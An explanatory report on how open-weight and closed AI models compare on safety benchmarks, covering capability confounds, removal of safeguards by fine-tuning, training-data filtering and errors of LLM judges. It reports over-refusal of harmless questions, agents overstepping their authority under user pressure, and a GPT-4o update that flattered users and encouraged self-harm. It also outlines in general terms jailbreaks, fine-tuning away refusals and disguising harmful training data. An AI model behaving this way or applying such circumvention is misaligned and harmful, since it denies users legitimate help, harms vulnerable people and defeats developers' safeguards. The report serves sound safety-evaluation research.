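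The group averages again hide large differences between models in the same group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and 54.5% of the harmful ones, so on this benchmark its refusals were worse than random. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, refused 8.8% of the harmless questions and 61.2% of the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found excessive caution about images in both groups, including in GPT-5.2 (closed) and Qwen3-VL (open-weight).

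### Do safety scores mostly measure ability?

If a safety benchmark mainly measures ability, a group of more capable models will look safer on it. In *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common such benchmarks are. They combined each model's results on a range of ability tests into one capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, which is 100% if both rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are exactly reversed. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability.

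The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, it was between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. For tests of knowledge useful for weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, it was between −81% and −88%, because more capable models know more, including dangerous things. Adjusting for capability would therefore shrink a closed group's lead on moral knowledge but could enlarge it on jailbreaks.

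Those results cover only models available by mid-2024, but later studies also find that the relationship depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose dangerous actions, reports that safety was "largely decoupled" from general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among both the most capable and the most vulnerable models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found a correlation of −0.47 between ability and successful attacks across ten models and ten languages, so attacks succeeded less often where ability was higher. After the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. This is good evidence that a model isn't less safe in a language merely because it performs worse in it, but it doesn't show whether more capable models are safer, because subtracting each model's average removes the differences between models.

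Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, all from 2024 and 2025. Sorting the models in their main table into ten closed and eight open-weight ones gives these averages:

| What the score measures | Closed (%) | Open-weight (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless records of agents' actions | 74 | 47 | 26 |
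| Recognising harmless and unsafe records alike | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Resisting instructions planted by an attacker | 83 | 57 | 26 |
| Not completing harmful tasks | 60 | 51 | 9 |

The closed group leads on every measure, but the gap ranges from 6 to 26 points. The first two rows even come from the same answers to the same benchmark, R-Judge. Its official score is an even worse guide, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models that produced valid answers. The row on planted instructions has the same weakness as harm per answer, because it leaves out answers that the scoring software couldn't read, including more than 60% of one model's answers.

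In the last row, the safest of the 18 models is Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, with 89%. It scores only 4% and 32% in the first and third rows. The benchmark behind the last row, AgentHarm, counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. For example, if a weak model attempts 80% of harmful tasks and succeeds at a quarter of those, it completes 20% of the tasks. If a strong model attempts 30% and succeeds at 90% of those, it completes 27%, so the weak model scores as safer even though it attempts far more harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues don't say how much of Llama's score comes from refusals and how much from failures, and a fair comparison would report the two separately.

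Ability, measured directly with two tests of academic knowledge, had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 in the original panel and +0.34 in a larger panel of 41 models. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 in the original panel and −0.16 in the larger one. The differences between panels could be due to chance, so these tests don't show a stable relationship between ability and safety.

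The developer seems to matter more. After adjusting for ability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leak scores and more than half in the jailbreak scores. Only seven developers had enough models for this calculation, and academic knowledge is an imperfect measure of what an agent can do. Even so, adjusting an open-closed gap for ability would still leave much of the difference between companies' safety training.

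## Does the answer depend on testing models as released or after modification?

Nearly all the scores in the previous sections describe open-weight models as their developers released them. But a person who wants help with a weapon can retrain a downloaded copy until it stops refusing, or find a copy that somebody else has already changed. Testing these modified versions can shift the result further than any choice discussed so far. Relabelling Kimi-VL moved one open-closed gap by 3.4 points, and the unusually wide gap in the hospital-robot study was 49 points. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from open-weight models, and the share of dangerous requests the models carried out rose from under 5% in most cases to as much as 95%.

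How much this matters depends on who is asking. If q is the share of harmful requests that people send to modified copies, then

overall harmful compliance = (1 − q) × rate as released + q × rate after modification

With rates of 5% and 95%, the overall figure is about 6% if q is 1%, and 50% if q is one half. Nobody knows q, because nobody monitors downloaded models. It is probably close to zero for bored teenagers, but may be close to one for a group planning an attack. Using a modified model need not take much skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

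Tests of released models are evidence about the compliance claim, and tests of modified models are evidence about the removal claim, so the two belong on separate specification curves. Pooling a result of 5% from one with 95% from the other would give a median of 50%, which doesn't describe what any user would encounter.

### Llama and Qwen without their safeguards

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, studied ten models from 2024: five from Meta's Llama 3 series and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured two things before and after removing the safeguards. Compliance was the share of dangerous requests a model carried out, from a set of 1,111 about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy was the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, whose questions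 are harmless enough that models seldom refuse them. Then

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − the same before removal

This safety gap compares two versions of one model, so it is a different quantity from the open-closed gap. The accuracy figures for biology were about 55% for the smallest Llama and 85% for the largest. If both complied with 5% of requests before and 95% after (rough figures, since the real rates varied by model and technique), the results would be:

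| Model | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. The gap widens with size because larger models know more, and refusal training hid that difference. Before removal, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so tests of only the released versions would have made the smallest and largest Llama look about equally safe.

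The growth is probably steeper than the table suggests. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the largest model scores about twice as high as the smallest, rather than one and a half times as high.

A small safety gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. A model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero because it would have no safeguards to remove. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, complied with far more requests as released than the other Llamas did, which narrows its gap without making it safer. For someone worried about misuse, the score after safeguards are removed is more informative than the gap.

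The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overstate the danger if models are less accurate on the dangerous ones. Some removal techniques also lowered the models' accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and another technique caused hardly any. The study covers only two model families, but the pattern held in both.

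### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before it released the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to modify the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

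The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, using specialist training data and practice at searching the web, and in hacking, using practice challenges. They left out AI systems improving themselves, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous there.

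They compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They chose o3 because OpenAI had judged that it fell below the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it presumably fell below the threshold too.

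| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | significantly better |
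| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | about equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | worse | not compared |

In the third row, the score depends heavily on whether the model was modified. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on that test because it refused every question. After modification, it scored above the experts' roughly 20%. On finding errors in protocols, it stayed below the experts even with extra training.

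Hacking was different because the released model never refused in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Additional training raised its score on professional challenges slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. Repeated attempts would help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think this might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but might deter an intruder who wants to avoid notice on a live system. Similarly, CAISI later found that Kimi K3's safeguards as released did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. So whether a study tests released or modified models may matter a great deal in biology but very little in hacking.

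OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. It said this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights. In the 2026 version of the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

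The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion less well than the comparison with other open-weight models. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by tricking it. This compares ability fairly, but the public has no access to that version. An open-weight model can therefore be less capable than a closed one and still be more useful to a criminal. Suppose o3 could do 60% of a set of harmful tasks and its service let through a fifth of the requests. A user would get help with 12% of the tasks. A modified gpt-oss that could do only 50% of the tasks but refused nothing would help with all of those.

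The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because people can download those too. Wallace and colleagues' main shortcut here was not giving the rival models the same malicious training. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which biases the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion. Whether existing open-weight models are the right baseline is a separate question about marginal risk.

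### What outsiders cannot check

Wallace and colleagues did not publish the modified weights and described the training only in outline, to avoid giving instructions to attackers. This is sensible, but outsiders have to take much of the study on trust because they don't have the modified model, OpenAI's internal training software, the private datasets, or a version of o3 without refusals. The figures also come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so they don't exactly match those for the released model.

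Outsiders can download gpt-oss and try to make it more dangerous than OpenAI did. A team that produced a much more capable model would prove OpenAI's estimate too low, but a failed attempt would prove very little, since the team might have had less skill or money. OpenAI's own failure to go further also proves little, because its "worst case" is only the worst produced so far. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and no attempt to restore biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers will also have better tools in later years, when the weights will still be in circulation.

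METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. OpenAI initially showed it an early draft of the paper and preliminary results. METR focused on whether the procedure could reveal if fine-tuning would push gpt-oss past OpenAI's thresholds. It did not try to fully assess the model's abilities or judge whether the weights should be released. The review is a useful check on the design but not an independent replication.

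### Most developers fall short of the standard

For most open-weight models there is much less to review. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It sets out four approaches to "proportional evaluation", meaning testing that accounts for the risks open weights introduce, which practices designed for closed models miss. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

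A standard test of a chatbot's refusals does not cover modified copies. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed this omission in mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for weapons risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published a short test of refusals for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Some developers may have run tests they never published.

A model that meets none of RAND's four criteria is not necessarily dangerous, since a very small model may have little harmful ability for anyone to bring out. But when open-weight models meet none of the criteria, published refusal scores will often be the only safety evidence available, and those scores describe the model as released, which is the version a determined attacker has the least reason to use.

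### Closed models are open to attack too

A fair comparison must also consider how attackers can misuse closed models. Users can jailbreak a closed model, or split a harmful project into questions that look harmless separately. Some can also retrain one through a paid fine-tuning service. *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that OpenAI sold such services for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can undo safeguards used services of this kind. An attacker may be able to disguise harmful training examples so that they pass the company's inspection.

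An unequal test can change how two models compare. In an invented example, an open-weight model carries out 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% after modification, while a closed model carries out 5% when asked plainly and 40% under persistent attack.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Open-closed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| as released | plain requests | 0 |
| modified | plain requests | 90 |
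| modified | under attack | 55 |
| as released | under attack | −35 |

The first row suits a business choosing between the two for ordinary customers. The third is the best guide to what a determined person could get from each. In the other two rows, only one side faces an attacker, and a paper that reported either row without saying so would mislead its readers.

The third row still leaves out what happens after a model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than three million a month from Hugging Face alone.

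### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

The best argument that open-weight models could withstand modification is that developers can remove dangerous texts from the training data, which should leave less for an attacker to recover. Refusal training teaches a model not to give out dangerous information, but that information stays in the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects.

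The researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out. Earlier work had found that attackers could undo other protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, so an attacker could do much more fine-tuning at a small fraction of the developer's cost. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently burdensome. A test of a modified model should therefore report how much effort the testers spent, because calling a model resistant means little without that information.

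Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second kind of protection after the main training helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The evidence from gpt-oss seems less favourable to filtering, although it tests a much weaker measure than removing a topic. OpenAI had cut several of the model's biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability but not the same cut, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology. But if a fact appears in a thousand documents, a model trained on five hundred of them will probably still learn it.

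Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best when developers remove whole scientific fields, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so their favourable view of it is not independent. Results are mixed for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could sometimes quickly recover knowledge that developers had excluded.

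Moonshot, a leading open-weight developer, recently tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%.

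| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. They left it slightly below an open-weight model from DeepSeek, which fits the company's stated aim, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because a model that learns to find and repair software flaws also learns most of what it needs to exploit them.

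The design differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts presumably affected only the later training and left intact whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Both scores are also for versions that Moonshot trained itself. To find out whether the cuts will last, somebody would have to fine-tune the released weights and measure how much work it takes to recover the missing 9.5 points.

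## Does the answer depend on who judges the answers?

A harmful compliance rate depends on a judge's verdicts, and two judges can produce different rates from the same answers. If a judge is too strict with both open-weight and closed models, both groups' rates rise, which needn't spoil the comparison. It is a serious problem if the judge makes more mistakes about one group than the other, because those mistakes can create a gap that isn't in the answers.

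### Keyword rules, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches an answer for stock refusal phrases. It needs almost no computation and always classifies the same text the same way. But it misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts an answer as a refusal even if the answer apologises and then gives the harmful instructions.

Gringras himself scored the refusal test by keywords in an early version of his scaffolding paper, contrary to his registered plan. He later had Gemini 3 Flash judge the answers and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 when Gemini judged the answers. The keyword rule also put the rate at which information leaked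 through a scaffold's intermediate calls at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% under Gemini. Keyword rules tend to misread an agent's wordy reasoning as partial compliance. The two methods roughly agreed on the fifth finding, a drop in over-refusal under map-reduce (15.3 points by keywords, 13.7 by Gemini).

A trained classifier is a language model, usually a small one, fine-tuned on labelled examples solely to judge text, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Classifiers do well on text that resembles their training examples, but attacks often produce text that doesn't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four classifiers. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and kept 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human readers rated only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a selection with equal numbers of harmful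 and harmless answers, the four classifiers did little better than guessing. This test is harder than ordinary use because the sample excluded obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right.

Most recent studies use a general language model with written instructions as the judge. Such a model handles unusual phrasing better, but its verdicts also reflect its own standard of safety. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six such judges the same answers. The judges' verdicts were fairly close on violence. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Rewriting the instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*,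 tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts seldom changed when the definition of safety differed from their own.

These judges are also inconsistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide which of two models had better answered each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures answer quality, not safety. When she ran the same comparison twice with the judge's randomness set to zero, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out.

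| Change to the judge | Prompts with a different outcome (%) | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 21.2 | about 1 |
| Told to put accuracy first | 26.9 | −0.5 |
| Told to give a verdict without reasoning | 41.6 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 0.2 |

If safety verdicts behave the same way, a group's average can be much steadier than the individual verdicts. Anyone relying on a single verdict, such as to decide whether a model has ever given out a working nerve agent recipe, should run the judge several times.

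Researchers usually check other judges against people, but people disagree too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a test of AI agents, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had pairs of students label 160 records of agents at work. The two students in a pair agreed 80.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 agreed with an individual student 78.1% of the time. The students spent about 90 seconds on each record, which cost just under a dollar. At that rate, having people label all 25,728 records in the study once would have cost about 22,500 dollars, so researchers understandably check only a sample.

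The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on what human judges are told to count as harmful. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would never run. Raters who counted only answers with usable instructions would report a lower rate from the same answers.

### How errors shrink a gap or create one

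Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, Se (sensitivity) the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and Sp (specificity) the share of safe answers that it passes. The judge then reports an unsafe rate of

p* = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the unsafe answers the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. If Se and Sp are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap times Se + Sp − 1. This is why the weak judges in the section on multiverse analysis cut a gap of 10 points to 5. Errors that are equal across groups can hide a gap but can't create one. They can reverse a gap only if the judge is worse than guessing.

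Error rates that differ between the groups can do both. Suppose 30% of answers are unsafe in each group, and the judge catches 90% of them in each. It correctly labels 95% of the closed models' safe answers as safe, but only 80% of the open-weight models'. The judge would then label 30.5% of the closed models' answers unsafe and 41% of the open-weight models', even though the true rates are equal.

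| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 30% | 30% |
| Unsafe answers caught (p × Se) | 27% | 27% |
| False alarms ((1 − p) × (1 − Sp)) | 3.5% | 14% |
| Reported unsafe rate | 30.5% | 41% |

The judge reports a gap of 10.5 points between two equally safe groups. This false gap here equals (1 − p) times the difference in Sp, so it grows as models become safer. If 5% of answers in each group were unsafe, the same judge would report a gap of about 14 points.

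A judge's errors can also make the less safe group look safer. Suppose 40% of the open-weight models' answers were unsafe, and the judge flagged only 60% of those, along with 5% of the safe ones. The measured unsafe rate would be 27%, below the closed models' 30.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents such a reversal on questions with known answers. Two judges marked biology answers from two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge scored it 12.7 points below Qwen and the other scored it 11.5 points below. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. For one judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fiedler studied correctness rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety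 judgments.

### Why the errors might differ between groups

Style may be one reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 language-model judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic answer safer, and most of the other judges also favored apologies, though one strongly disfavored them. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Making the answers longer without changing their meaning changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points, so wordiness affected these judges far less than it affects a keyword rule.

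*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. If 30% of a group's answers were unsafe, a 24-point increase would lower the group's reported unsafe rate by about 7 points. Style distorts the gap between open and closed models only if the two groups write differently. Researchers could check this by counting apologies and measuring the length of refusals in each group.

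Visible reasoning could also make the result depend on the judge. Anyone can read an open-weight model's reasoning, but closed services often hide or summarise theirs. A study that gives the judge everything a model writes therefore includes more text from open-weight models, and the extra text is harder to judge. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and reports an average F1 score of 66.3% on reasoning and 70.5% on final answers. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found an even smaller difference between reasoning and final answers when it compared language-model judges with people.

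Training a classifier on reasoning seems to help. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), a classifier trained this way scored 87.5%, while three others scored 79% to 81%. A simpler solution is to remove the reasoning and judge only the final answers, as Gringras did, and to report any harm in the reasoning separately.

Weaker models may also write answers that are harder to judge. The classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were slightly less accurate on small models' answers than on large models' answers. For plain requests, one classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This could affect comparisons between open-weight and closed models, because open-weight samples usually include more small models. But the study had no closed models, so it can't show whether judges make more mistakes about one group than the other.

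False alarms build up over repeated attempts, just as rare harmful answers do. One attack in the same audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any answer. On one of the models, it ranked as the best attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the worst afterward. If a test allows more attempts on open-weight models because their users face no limits, it also gives the judge more chances to flag their harmless answers by mistake.

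### When a developer's model judges its own family

Most general-purpose judges are versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are closed. If judges favour models from their own developer, the closed group will usually benefit.

Some studies find that judges favour models from their own provider. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of chatbots and psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave Gemini's answers an average of 4.14, while judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same answers 3.16. Part of that difference is probably due to Gemini's general leniency, since it flagged 9.7% of conversational turns about crises as failures and Claude flagged 30.8%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the apparent order of the models changed when the researchers excluded each model's own-provider judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, statistically separated favouritism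 from general strictness. A modest preference for the judge's own model family remained, but it hardly affected how the models compared.

Other studies find almost no sign that judges favor models from their own company. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced one of its three judges with DeepSeek-V4-Pro whenever that judge came from the same company as the model under test. The share of answers judged safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which chance could explain. In *DistressBench* (2026), 11 of the 25 models shared a developer with a judge, and none gained materially from it. Both studies used panels, which dilute any one judge's bias, so they are better evidence that panels limit bias than that individual judges are fair.

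Bias towards one company's models also has a limited effect on a large group's average. If GPT-5.4, the judge in the hospital-robot study, had scored all 12 GPT models 20 points too favourably, this would have lowered the average for the 26 closed models by about 9 points, less than a quarter of the 41-point gap.

### Twelve ways to instruct one judge

Small differences in the wording of a judge's instructions also matter. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions told the judge to assess an answer either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it the role of an experienced expert or used neutral language. Each of these four combinations had three wordings with the same meaning and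 the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% when only the judge's instructions changed. Most of this variation came from rewording the instructions rather than from the larger choices. For example, the rate was 15.3% with instructions that called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% with another version that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist".

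Zhang did not compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the published rates make it possible. DeepSeek V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 are open-weight, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are closed. The gaps between the group means, in points, are:

| Instructions | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 4.6 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
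| As a whole, expert role | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| As a whole, neutral | 4.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

With DeepSeek included, the closed group looks safer under all 12 sets of judge instructions, but the size of its lead varies fourfold. Without DeepSeek, the gap ranges from −1.8 to 2.1 points, and each group comes out ahead under six of the 12 sets. So when the choice of models leaves the groups close together, the judge instructions can determine which one looks safer.

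Copyright requests cause most of the instability. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the share of copyright answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the instructions, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and at most 5.4 for any other category. Judges evidently disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text does harm. A researcher studying weapons risks can leave copyright out and get much steadier results. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instruction wording is most accurate.

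### Four judges and twelve agents

Jia and colleagues used four judges from the start. They put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated jobs, each under two sets of permissions, while a simulated user pressed the agent to overstep its authority. In one job, an agent has to update a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick each judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and the researchers averaged the four verdicts for the overall comparison.

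Neither open nor closed models were consistently safer in these tests. The two Claude models behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of runs, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 80%. But two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, behaved unsafely in more than 70% of runs, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate after the Claude models. The group averages could still differ despite this overlap.

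The four judges mostly agreed with one another on more than 85% of runs. A mechanical check, which recorded whether the agent had used a forbidden tool, agreed with each of them on 81% to 85%. That is reassuring because whether an agent used a forbidden tool doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Jia and colleagues publish each judge's results only as charts. A numerical ranking would show directly whether any judge would have separated the open-weight agents from the closed ones.

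### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are safe. If two judges each call 98% of answers safe at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that one judge gave the same safety verdict on translated versions of an answer 98.7% of the time, but its agreement was only 0.09 on a chance-corrected measure similar to κ.

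Two further studies checked their judges with particular care. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a judge from a company whose models it wasn't testing, and had a person label answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept sound and video, used the majority verdict of five language models and checked it against the judgments of three people.

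| Study | Judge | Answers or runs with human labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 | κ = 0.86 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | majority of five language models | 500 | κ = 0.78 |
| *Chain of Risk* | two language models | 80 | κ = 0.74 for final answers |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 160 | 78% raw agreement |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | four trained classifiers | 2,746 | little better than 50% raw agreement |

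The human raters in the *Omni-SafetyBench* check agreed with one another at κ = 0.84, so its judges came close to the practical limit. The last row is so much worse partly because the classifiers are older and partly because every answer in it had already triggered an alarm. A good overall figure also doesn't show where the errors fall, since a judge could agree with people on 90% of all answers and still make most of its mistakes about one group.

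### Several judges, human labels and a correction

Using several judges from different developers, and none from a company whose models are being tested, reduces the influence of any one judge's biases but doesn't remove errors the judges share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels matched human judgments better than single judges did but still favoured answers containing apologies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three classifiers were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Reporting the open-closed gap separately for each judge is therefore more informative than reporting only the panel's average, and each judge can be one option in a specification curve.

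Human labels allow a researcher to correct the errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers, using it to estimate Se and Sp, and then solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

p = (p* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the worked example, this gives (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 30% for the open-weight group and (0.305 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 30% for the closed group, so the false gap disappears. But the labels have to come from both groups. If the researcher measured the judge's errors only on closed models' answers and applied them to both groups, the open-weight rate would be 42.4%, and the correction would widen the false gap from 10.5 points to 12.4.

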